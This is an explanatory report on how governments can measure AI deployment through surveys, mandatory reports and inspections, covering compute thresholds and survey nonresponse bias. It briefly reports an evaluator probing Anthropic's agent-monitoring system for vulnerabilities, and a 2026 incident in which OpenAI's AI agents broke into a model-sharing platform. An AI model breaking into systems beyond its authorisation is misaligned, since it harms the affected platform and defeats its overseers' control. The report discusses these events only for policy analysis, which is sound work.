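# How governments can measure what AI firms deploy: surveys, mandatory reports and inspections

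## What governments need to know, and three ways of finding out

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches most people through firms, and those firms hold most of the records of where it runs and what it does. A government that wants to regulate AI, or to decide whether it should, has to get this information from them. It can send firms a questionnaire, pass a law that requires them to report, or send its own staff to inspect them. Financial supervisors and environmental agencies have long done all three, so most of the evidence on how well each method works comes from banks and polluters, and far less comes from AI firms.

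### Where AI systems run

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use. The International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, separates internal deployment, for use by the developer itself, from external deployment to the public or to private customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on that passage. Officials measuring deployment need a finer division, because different companies can hold the records of use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes a chain in which a developer trains a model, a host runs it on servers, and an application firm builds the product that people see. One company may do all three.

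| Form of deployment | Example | Who holds the records of use |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | ChatGPT, which OpenAI develops, hosts and offers to anyone | The developer |
| Sale through a programming interface, a channel by which other firms' software sends requests to the model | Mistral Large, which Microsoft hosts on its Azure servers | The host |
| Use by a customer firm | Duolingo Max, a language-learning application that runs on GPT-4 | The application firm, and in part the host |
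| Internal use | OpenAI's researchers using their coding agent, Codex, to debug the training of new Codex versions | The developer alone |

The two middle rows describe the same transaction from the vendor's side and the customer's side, so an official who adds the vendors' customers to the customers' systems counts it twice. Some public releases also leave no central record. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and Stein and colleagues point out that the hosts may be small and scattered.

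Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. Stix and colleagues limit it to systems that only the developing organisation can use, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it in much the same way. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that a developer both sells and uses for its own research. A wider definition, covering any use by a developer of its own model for its own work, is better, at least for counting. Under the narrow definition, a model drops out of the figures on the day it goes on sale, even though nothing inside the firm has changed.

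Internal use, however it is defined, is the hardest form of deployment to see because it produces none of the outside evidence that a public product does. Kwon and Casper note that a product on the market leads to user reports, press coverage, outside research and scrutiny by rivals, regardless of what its maker discloses.

### What there is to know

About any of these deployments a government may want to know which systems run, how widely, what they can do, and what goes wrong.

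Governments need an inventory of the AI systems in use that lists each model, its version, the firm that uses it and the task. Stein and colleagues suggest measuring how widely the systems run by the number of users and the amount of inference (the computation a model performs when it answers a request), broken down by industry or region. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers show what their systems can do by disclosing scores on a few public tests of software and research work, and say where a model inside the firm has moved ahead of the models on sale. Governments also need to know about serious incidents, which recent laws in California and the European Union require frontier developers (the makers of the most capable general-purpose models) to report. They need to know about near misses too, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

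These quantities are of limited use separately. Ten wrongful loan refusals amount to a far higher error rate if the model handled a hundred applications than if it handled a million. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link data on use with data on harm. But different firms hold the two kinds of data. A developer can test its model but rarely learns what happened to a loan applicant, while the bank that knows the applicant may know little about the model.

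### Asking, obliging and looking

Authorities usually start with a voluntary survey, a questionnaire that firms may ignore without penalty. When the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked its members how they follow AI in finance, it received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Surveys of firms were the most common method, according to the Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), and a small majority of them were voluntary. The authority pays for designing the survey, chasing replies and often a round of calls to clarify the answers. Firms that respond spend staff time doing so.

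Governments have to spend more to get better answers. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mailed a questionnaire to about 1,200 medium and large water systems and sent consultants to visit 603 small ones. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how regulators get information from industry, reports response rates of 90 percent for the small systems and 69 percent overall, which implies a little under 60 percent for the mailed questionnaires. The visits may not explain the whole gap, because the systems visited were also smaller.

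Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to send specified information to an authority, by a deadline or after some event. Its main advantage is that firms with bad news can no longer simply decline to take part. Under the US law on toxic substances, as it stood in 2004, a firm that failed to report could be fined up to $25,000 a day. The authority needs a statute, staff to read the reports, and some political capital, since firms resent paperwork. It also has to know beforehand what to ask, because firms rarely volunteer more than the form requires. Coglianese and colleagues add that it is very hard to prove a report is incomplete, though a missing one is obvious. Firms have to keep records, and they risk having what they file lead to stricter rules or reach a competitor.

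In a supervisory inspection, the authority examines a firm's records, systems and staff itself. This is the most expensive instrument per firm, because it takes skilled people and usually a legal right of entry. After September 2001, the EPA had little power to compel visits, so it asked several dozen chemical plants to let it check their security, and a few cooperated. An inspected firm gives up staff time and some control over what outsiders learn. An exercise at the AI developer Anthropic gives an idea of how long an inspection might take and what it might find. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic cooperated with this exercise, and an inspector without the company's goodwill might need longer.

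### Five ways a figure goes wrong

Suppose an authority reports that half of all banks use AI in lending. The country has 200 banks, and 180 are on the authority's list. Of these, 120 answered its survey, and 60 said yes. If all 80 banks that were unlisted or didn't answer use AI in lending, the true share is 70 percent; if none do, it is 30 percent. The range is this wide because the list is incomplete and some listed banks didn't answer. Three other kinds of error can make the answers the authority did receive inaccurate.

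The reporting population is the list of firms or systems that a survey or reporting duty is meant to cover, and the government gets no information from a firm that is not on it. Kwon and Casper observe that SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, has no registration mechanism to identify the companies it covers. New York's RAISE Act has one, but it identifies only the developers, not the systems they run internally.

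Missing responses do little harm if the firms that do not respond resemble those that do. If they differ, the results will have nonresponse bias. There is reason to expect this bias when questions are voluntary, because firms with something favourable to show are more likely to respond.

The Financial Stability Board found that when financial firms buy a model and then modify it, some call it "third-party" and others call it "internally developed". A table of dependence on outside suppliers based on these labels will be wrong, even though neither group is lying.

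**Strategic underreporting** occurs when a firm leaves out or understates information because the truth would harm its interests. The drug company Eli Lilly omitted overseas deaths from its application to sell Oraflex in the United States. The drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths there by the time the company withdrew it and pleaded guilty.

Delay can make an accurate figure out of date. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded to the Financial Stability Board collected AI data every year, and none collected it more often.

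It can be hard to tell whether a company withheld information by mistake or on purpose. The EPA once waived penalties for five years for companies that handed over studies of toxic substances they should already have disclosed, and it received 11,000 studies. Some of the companies said the earlier rules had been ambiguous, which may well be true for some of the studies. The amnesty showed how much was missing from the EPA's files, but not how much of it companies had withheld deliberately.

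### One loan-screening model, seen three ways

An imaginary bank licenses a language model from a vendor. The model reads each loan application, summarises the applicant's payslips and bank statements, and recommends approval, refusal or a closer look. A loan officer makes the final decision.

In a voluntary survey, a bank might report that it uses AI from an outside supplier in lending, with human review. Combined with other banks' answers, this gives a first estimate of how common the practice is, but it doesn't show how thorough the human review is. The answer may also come from a compliance department that has never seen the lending team's software, or the bank may not respond at all.

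A reporting duty would require the bank to state each quarter which model and version it used, how many applications the model screened, how many it recommended refusing, how often officers overruled it and how many applicants complained. The authority could then compare banks and follow changes over time, but it would still depend on each bank's own count. If officers click "reviewed" after two seconds, the form still records a human decision. Applicants whom the model wrongly marked down won't appear among the complaints if they never learned why. The bank may also not notice if the vendor changes the model between reports.

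Inspectors could examine the logs, time the reviews, and have experienced officers reassess a sample of refused applications. They could also run the same application twice with one detail changed. Of the three instruments, only inspection shows how the decisions are really made. But each inspection covers one bank in one period, and it may not extend to the bank's AI suppliers, which are often outside the reach of financial supervisors. The bank cannot always supply the missing information. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports that in the Bank of England's 2026 survey only 24 percent of financial firms said they knew their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

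European bank supervisors followed a similar sequence with credit scoring, the rating of borrowers. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual data collection that covered 110 large banks in 2024 and showed that the use of AI for credit scoring was rising. The supervisors then held workshops with 13 of the banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. They learned that the models were mostly decision trees, a simpler technique than a language model, that banks had generally built them in house, and that only a few banks effectively applied data-quality standards. A yes-or-no report on AI use could not have shown this. But the supervisors still relied on what the banks chose to explain, and ECB Banking Supervision did not treat the workshops as a supervisory assessment. Separate on-site inspections had repeatedly raised questions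 about how well banks could track what their digital projects earned or cost them.

### How far banks and polluters are a guide

Banks, polluters and AI developers all know more about their own activities than the authorities do, and disclosing the truth can harm them. Coglianese and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration, while building a case for regulating tobacco, had a laboratory test whether manufacturers had added nicotine to cigarettes. The staff repeated their tests hundreds of times and got nothing useful. Much better information came from inside the industry. Firms in such an industry share an interest in silence, since anything one reveals can help the regulator write stricter rules for all of them. But a firm that can control a risk cheaply may gain by disclosing it, because the new rule will hurt its rivals more.

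AI developers face similar incentives. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing the share of computing power a developer devotes to internal work can reveal its research strategy to competitors, and admitting that its models work with little human oversight can attract regulators. So it is reasonable to expect AI firms to withhold and understate information in the same ways supervisors have seen elsewhere, but the comparison is a weaker guide to how much they will do so.

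There are few frontier developers, so a single bad report can distort the overall results, and there are hardly any peers to compare it with. By contrast, if one of 110 banks understates its figures, the average moves only slightly and the bank may stand out against its peers. With so few developers, even a published average may let each company work out roughly what the others reported. However, the small number also means that an authority could examine every developer.

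AI also changes faster than a factory or a loan book. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, names rapid innovation and limited data on uptake as the two main obstacles financial authorities face in monitoring AI risks. The problem is worse inside a developer, because staff can continuously retrain a model and connect it to other systems, with no release date to mark the change. A quarterly report might describe a system that has since changed.

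The hardest problem may be the lack of an agreed unit. Environmental agencies count tonnes of a pollutant and bank supervisors count money. For AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions computing cost and number of users as possible thresholds for deciding whom a rule covers, and advises lawmakers to be ready to change the measure as well as the threshold value. Test scores also become less useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Charnock and colleagues would ask developers what share of their internal computing goes to models doing sensitive work, measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). A large model performs more operations per token than a small one, so two developers with identical habits could accurately report different shares if they used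 different units.

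## Deciding what to count and which firms to list

An official who counts AI has to choose the unit first. The main options are the firm, the use case (a single task that AI performs, such as screening loan applications), the model, the user and the volume of use. Even at a single company, one of these counts can rise while another falls.

### One bank counted five ways

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 employees. In the first year, it uses eight small models for 20 tasks, and 600 clerks draft customer letters with an AI assistant. In the second year, it replaces six of the models with one large model from a vendor and finds 15 more tasks for it. It also gives the letter drafting to an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps on its own), which runs overnight without the clerks. Another 100 employees start using AI for other things.

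| Unit | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 1 | 1 | None |
| Use cases | 20 | 35 | Up 75 percent |
| Models | 8 | 3 | Down by more than half |
| Employees using AI | 2,000 | 1,500 | Down 25 percent |
| Requests to models each month | 2 million | 12 million | Six times as many |

An authority that tracked models would think the bank was retreating from AI, and one that tracked requests would think the opposite.

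The right unit depends on what the government wants to decide. Counting the firms that use AI is easy and shows how far it has spread, but the figure tells a government little once nearly every bank uses it. Counting use cases suits a regulator of lending or insurance, whose rules attach to particular tasks, but firms may divide those uses differently. One bank may list "customer service" as a single use and another may list twelve. Counting models is useful mostly across firms, because a flaw in a model that fifty banks share will reach all fifty. A labour ministry will want to count users, but that count leaves out agents that work without any. Calculating error rates requires the volume of use, but in a combined total, a filter that checks every card payment can obscure a few thousand loan decisions. Inside a frontier developer, the natural measure of volume is computing power, and Anthropic's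 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists its allocation as one of three things the public should see.

If an authority can collect only one kind of record, it should collect one for each use case, listing the model, version, supplier and monthly volume. Officials can total these records by firm or model, but they could not work out the tasks from a count of firms alone. The authority should ask for the number of users separately, because one employee may appear under several tasks.

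Estimates of AI use also depend on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, found that 18 percent of US firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025. The figure was 32 percent when firms were weighted by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 workers counted a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. The unweighted figure is lower because most firms are small, and small firms use AI less.

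### What financial authorities count

The Financial Stability Board found no common practice among the authorities it surveyed in early 2025. Some used the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act or the one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Others had written their own, and a few had none. Over a third of the supervisors had some regular reporting on AI. Just over half of those that collected data published the totals.

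The Board's October 2025 study proposes a long list of direct and proxy indicators. For adoption, the direct indicators include an inventory of use cases, broken down by financial activity, type of AI and importance to the business, and the share of institutions using AI, broken down by use case, kind of model and size of firm. The proxies are patent applications, AI-related jobs and spending on technology.

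Proxies such as patent counts place no burden on firms, but they can mislead. The AI share of patent applications by the largest US banks grew for most of a decade and then levelled off for three years, while a government survey of businesses showed AI use among US lenders rising sharply in 2025. The two series cover different groups, so they don't strictly conflict. But a bank that licenses a vendor's model has no invention to patent, so patent counts miss what has become the easiest way to adopt AI.

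Other indicators measure how much institutions rely on the same suppliers. The Board suggests counting the critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers, and the systemically important institutions whose critical operations depend on outside AI. It also suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model, since those sharing a model might make similar trades at the same time. This last count is only a proxy, because the Board knows of no direct measure of whether AI makes markets move together.

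The authorities described three main obstacles. Definitions are unsettled, for example on how to classify a vendor model that a bank has modified, so firms' answers are hard to compare. Collecting the data is expensive. Judging which AI services are critical is also hard, and the Board doubts that surveys alone can do it. A tool that summarises payslips looks minor on a form, but if the bank has let go of the staff who used to read them, lending stops when the tool fails. Authorities could judge this better by using a questionnaire to ask how long the task could wait during an outage and whether employees could still do it by hand.

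Many authorities collect reports of cyber incidents but don't separate out those that involve AI. The authorities that the Board interviewed preferred to keep their rules neutral between technologies, for consistency. Adding a tick box for AI to the existing form would be a simple way to count these incidents while keeping the rules neutral.

### How new wording moved the American figure

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. From September 2023 to October 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes climbed gradually to about 10 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau replaced that phrase with "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17 percent. It then stayed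 between 17 and 20 percent until early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The rise that November came from the change in the question, not from a rush to adopt AI. A furniture maker that used AI to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. European data suggest that many firms are in this position. Of the EU firms that use AI, only about 21 percent use it in production, compared with 35 percent in marketing and sales and 31 percent in organising business processes.

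The new wording may still miss many firms that use AI. In early 2025 about 7 percent of US firms reported using AI in production. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production, so the St. Louis Fed projected that 34 percent of US firms were using AI for something. Only half that share reported using AI when asked the reworded question. One likely reason for the gap is that the European survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and a manager may recognise one of them without thinking of it as AI. Special editions of the US survey with longer lists did produce higher rates. The European survey also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the St. Louis Fed found that dropping them from the US figures changed little. The 34 percent projection holds only if American firms spread AI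 across their departments as European ones do.

The old question tracked changes in AI use better than it measured the level. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of firms expected in early 2025 to be using AI six months later, and by midyear actual use had risen to roughly that level. Firms seem to have interpreted the question consistently, even though it missed most of their AI use. The low level was still misleading. Surveys of US workers found 35 to 40 percent using AI on the job, while the survey of firms showed 5 to 7 percent, and several early papers cited the gap as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among businesses.

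An authority that has to reword a question should ask a random half of the firms the old version for one round and the rest the new version. Analysts can then use the ratio of the two results to join the old series to the new one. Without that ratio, they can't tell how much of a jump is real and how much comes from the new wording.

### Drawing the line for frontier developers

Frontier AI developers need no licence, so a survey of them can't start from a register of licensed firms, as a survey of banks can. Laws instead define these developers by what they build, usually by whether they used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. Similarly, US factories must report toxic releases only if they handle more than a set quantity of a chemical.

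California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the developer applies. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must publish a safety framework and send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

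The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and has no revenue condition. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties.

A cluster of 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity, would reach the EU's threshold in just under ten days and California's in about 96. An official with a developer's records can calculate training compute the same way, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of capacity in use and the training time in seconds.

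California set its threshold of 10²⁶ operations when many people expected frontier models to outgrow it. In early 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger, in a note reproduced by Willison, a software developer and blogger. Models did become far more capable, though often without crossing the threshold. In December 2026 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The same post disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays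 a clarification from Anthropic that its count already includes later stages of training.

### Missed models and missed developers

Anthropic probably still belongs on California's list despite the disclosure. One model over the line makes a company a frontier developer, and the word "most" in the disclosure allows for several. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from outside the companies and replied to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded 10²⁶. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million. But California probably still lacks reports on many of Anthropic's models.

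SB 53's duties attach to models. A frontier developer must report incidents that involve "its frontier models", but if a model just below the 10²⁶ threshold causes one, the law encourages a report without requiring it. If a developer releases ten models and only two pass the threshold, the required reports cover a fifth of its models, even if the list of developers is complete.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ compute line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). In that incident, in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that SB 53 did not apply. A lower line might not have brought the incident under the law, because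 SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly, mostly by deaths, injuries or very large losses.

Missing a whole developer is worse than missing one model from a listed company, because officials at least know whom to ask about the model. A developer whose models all fall below the reporting threshold files nothing, and the authority may never know to look for it. Efficient training methods make this more likely, since a newcomer can copy them without spending enough to draw attention. Much of the hardware is also outside the best-known firms. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used under half. Much of the rest surely runs ordinary products, but an authority can't assume that these five are the only developers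 it needs to list.

A law can cover the missed models by extending a listed developer's duties to every model it sells or uses internally, except those far weaker than its best. This would not cover the missed developers, and including them requires a lower threshold for listing or a different test.

### What else could decide who is on the list

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. These are sensible standards for any authority, but none of the alternatives meets all of them.

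| Basis for listing | When the developer knows | Who can check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | An authority with access to chip records; others can only estimate | Capable models that took little compute to train |
| Revenue | When the year's accounts close | Auditors and tax authorities | Developers that sell little, or keep their best models internal |
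| Research spending | When it sets its budget | Auditors, if they agree on what counts as AI research | Small teams building on other people's work |
| Capability tests | After training | Evaluators with access to the model | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Designation by name | When the authority tells it | Anyone, if the authority publishes its reasons | Developers that the authority has not heard of |

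The best argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The developer has to plan a large training run, book the chips and pay for them, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will use. The authority can therefore have the company on its list, and perhaps a first report in hand, before anyone uses the model. Compute is also easier to agree on than whether a model is dangerous, because two engineers with the same logs should reach nearly the same total.

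Whether a model crosses SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations can be disputed. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks several of them used fewer than 10²⁶, which would make his guess for those models at least three times too high. Outsiders therefore can't yet check compliance with the threshold without the developer's records. SB 53 also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, although many chips can do about twice as many operations in the same time with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and California's definition doesn't expressly add the larger model's training to the small model's total.

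The more serious problem is that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train will take 10²⁵ about two years later. Lowering the threshold from California's 10²⁶ to Europe's 10²⁵ would then keep models of that ability covered for about two more years.

Capability tests are meant to measure what governments worry about, and they can register changes that measures of early training miss. In the figures that Radar Digital takes from Kaplan's post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and staff may already be using it by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)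 report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Capability is a good basis for deciding what a listed developer must report, but a poor one for finding developers, because an authority can't test the models of a company it doesn't know about.

Revenue and spending thresholds are easy to audit and exclude small companies. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test is the valuable addition because it covers companies that don't release their models and so earn nothing from them. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic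 more than most rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a rule that may burden it more than its competitors, though only Anthropic can see the data behind its belief about efficiency.

The proposal's weakness is that it lists only firms that meet both the compute test and the spending test. This leaves out any developer below 10²⁵ operations, however much it spends. If meeting either test were enough, the list would include high-spending developers below that threshold. It would also include some companies, such as carmakers, that spend heavily on AI without training any general-purpose model, but they could file a one-line return saying so. That seems a small burden for a more complete list.

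Designation can fill some of the remaining gaps. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission apply the systemic-risk rules to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above that threshold. Designation is slow and companies can contest it, so it works better for occasional exceptions than as the main way of building a list. The authority also needs a reason to look at a particular company, such as a strong test score, a sudden growth in users or a tip from an employee.

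Someone also needs the authority to change the thresholds. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can enact it. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with legal limits on its discretion. If efficiency improves anywhere near as fast as in the example above, the list of firms will be out of date much of the time unless the authority can adjust the thresholds by regulation, without waiting for a new statute.

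## Running a voluntary survey and allowing for firms that do not answer

Even with a good list of firms, an authority that sends out a voluntary questionnaire will get answers from only some of them. The Bank of England, which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates a much wider range of financial firms, have surveyed UK finance about AI four times. In the last three rounds, 58, 75 and then 86 percent of respondents were using AI. A different set of firms answered each time, so the increase may not reflect steady growth in AI use.

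### Four surveys of UK finance

| Survey | Firms invited | Firms that answered | Response rate | Respondents using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost 300 | 106 | A little over a third | Two thirds |
| 2022 | 168 | 71 | 42 percent | 58 percent |
| 2024 | Not stated | 118 | Unknown | 75 percent |
| 2026 | Open to all firms | 196, of which 105 in full | None can be calculated | 86 percent |

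The first two figures in the last column are a reason to compare the rest with caution. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019) reported that two thirds of respondents "already use" machine learning, in which software learns from data. By 2022 the share had apparently fallen to 58 percent. UK banks surely didn't abandon machine learning in between, so the respondents or the definitions must have changed. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reported that 72 percent were "using or developing" machine learning. The 58 percent comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which split the earlier figure into firms using the technology and firms planning to. The 2024 survey also asked about AI in general, and a change of wording alone can change a figure substantially.

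The 2022 report has the best account of who answered. The Bank approached 73 firms and 51 replied (70 percent). The FCA approached 95 and 20 replied (21 percent). One possible reason for the gap is that the Bank's firms deal with their supervisors all the time. The 2024 report thanks the surveyed firms' supervisors for their support, and a bank may find it awkward to ignore a form its own supervisor asked about.

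The Bank had also put several small firms on its 2022 list because it considered them advanced in machine learning. Choosing firms this way makes sense for spotting new uses early, but it pushes up any estimate of how common the technology is. No small fintech firms or start-ups replied. According to the report, firms may be more likely to respond if they already use machine learning, and the findings do not represent the whole industry.

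For the fourth survey, the regulators changed how they recruited firms. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), a notice from the law firm Burges Salmon, described the survey as voluntary, encouraged all firms to complete it and gave a public link that stayed open until 31 July. An open link brings in more firms, but without a count of invitations, the regulators can't calculate a response rate. It also changes how firms select themselves. Uninterested firms drop out when an authority writes to a chosen list, whereas an open link draws only firms interested enough to notice the survey and come forward.

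The regulators published the results on 26 October 2026 in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). They cautioned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years, according to *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an account of the findings by the Scottish technology news site DIGIT.

### How far silent firms can move a figure

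Suppose an authority invites all 200 firms on its list, 120 answer, and 103 of those, or 86 percent, use AI. The true rate is then between 51.5 percent, if none of the 80 firms that did not answer uses AI, and 91.5 percent, if all of them do. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40 percent of the firms did not answer.

To get a single estimate, the authority has to assume something about the silent firms. If 60 percent of them use AI, they add 48 users, and the true rate is 151 out of 200, or 75.5 percent. The survey is then about 10 points too high. The general formula is:

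bias = share of firms not answering × (rate among respondents − rate among nonrespondents)

Here the bias is 0.4 × (85.8 − 60), or 10.3 points. The formula works because the true rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size. If firms that do not answer use AI at the same rate as those that do, the bias is zero, even if only a tenth of firms reply.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2022 survey. About 41 of the 71 respondents were using machine learning and 97 invited firms did not answer, so between 24 and 82 percent of the invited firms were using it. Neither end of that range is plausible, but applying the respondents' 58 percent to the whole industry assumes that the firms that did not answer resembled those that did, which the Bank had reason to doubt. For 2024 and 2026, nobody outside the regulators can work out even this range, because the number of invited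 firms is not public.

### Has AI use in UK finance really risen?

AI use has probably grown, but the survey figures are consistent with very different histories. Suppose firms that use AI are twice as likely to answer an AI survey as firms that don't. If 60 percent of firms use AI, the survey will show 75 percent. If use grows to 75 percent, the survey will show 86 percent. These results match the published figures for 2024 and 2026. In this scenario, use grew by 15 percentage points rather than the published 11, and both published figures are far too high.

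The survey would also find 75 percent and then 86 percent if 75 percent of firms used AI in both years and only the mix of firms replying changed. This would happen if all firms were equally likely to answer in 2024, but AI users were twice as likely as other firms to answer in 2026, with the open link. This second explanation is less believable, given how much AI improved and spread in those two years, but the headline figures can't rule it out.

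The mix of sectors can have a similar effect. In 2024, 95 percent of the 19 insurers and 94 percent of the 18 international banks that replied were using AI, which implies about 66 percent among the other 81 firms. Insurers and international banks made up just under a third of respondents. If they had made up half, the overall figure would have been about 80 percent without any firm changing its use of AI.

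A matched panel would separate real growth from a change in respondents. The regulators would compare each firm that answered both surveys with itself. If there were 60 such firms, and 45 of them used AI in 2024 and 48 in 2026, use within the panel would have risen from 75 to 80 percent. The headline figure rose by 11 points, so more than half of that rise would come from differences between the firms that left and the firms that joined. If use within the panel rose to 86 percent instead, the regulators could be much more confident that the trend was real.

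A panel can also be unrepresentative, because firms that answer twice are probably more interested in AI than firms that answer once, and because it cannot include a company founded since the first round. National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter from a US report on surveys, warns that a bias in the first round may persist and that dropouts can then make it worse. But it also points out that the authority knows a good deal about firms that answered the first round, so it can check whether those that later drop out were different. Only the Bank and the FCA can match firms across rounds, because they anonymise the results before publication. Doing so would take them very little work, and they should publish the panel figure beside the headline figure in the next report.

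Surveys of other populations don't help much in judging the level of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. The US Census Bureau's figure for American businesses was under 20 percent at about the same time. Differences in country, questions and firm size could all contribute to this gap, as could nonresponse.

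### Autonomous agents and outside vendors

The most quoted finding of 2026 may be that only 2 percent of firms had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy, meaning agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement as they work. Only the 105 firms that completed the full survey answered the detailed questions on agents, so the figure represents about two firms. The other 91 firms counted as respondents did not answer those questions. If five of them had such agents, the share among all 196 respondents would be 3.6 percent, nearly double the reported figure.

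The firms that finished the long form were also probably better organised than the rest. DIGIT reports that 94 percent of them had firm-wide AI policies or standards, and 80 percent had already deployed some kind of agent. A firm with an AI policy and someone in charge of it can fill in a long questionnaire about agents, but a firm whose teams have set up agents on their own may have nobody who can.

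The 2024 report also gave a figure of 2 percent, but that was the share of AI *use cases* with fully autonomous decision-making, not a share of firms, so the match does not show that nothing has changed. A bank with one autonomous agent among 500 systems would count fully toward the 2026 figure but barely affect the 2024 one. The finding that most agents assist people is still fairly safe. Of the full respondents, 80 percent used agents to support decisions, 46 percent had agents that act within fixed rules, and 22 percent had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Even a large bias would be unlikely to reverse that order.

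Another weakness is that a few firms can largely decide the figures on outside vendors, because the percentages count systems, not firms. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that vendors supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning likely to have a large effect on the business, up from 35 percent in 2024. The ten firms with the most systems, about a twentieth of the respondents, reported 43 percent of all systems.

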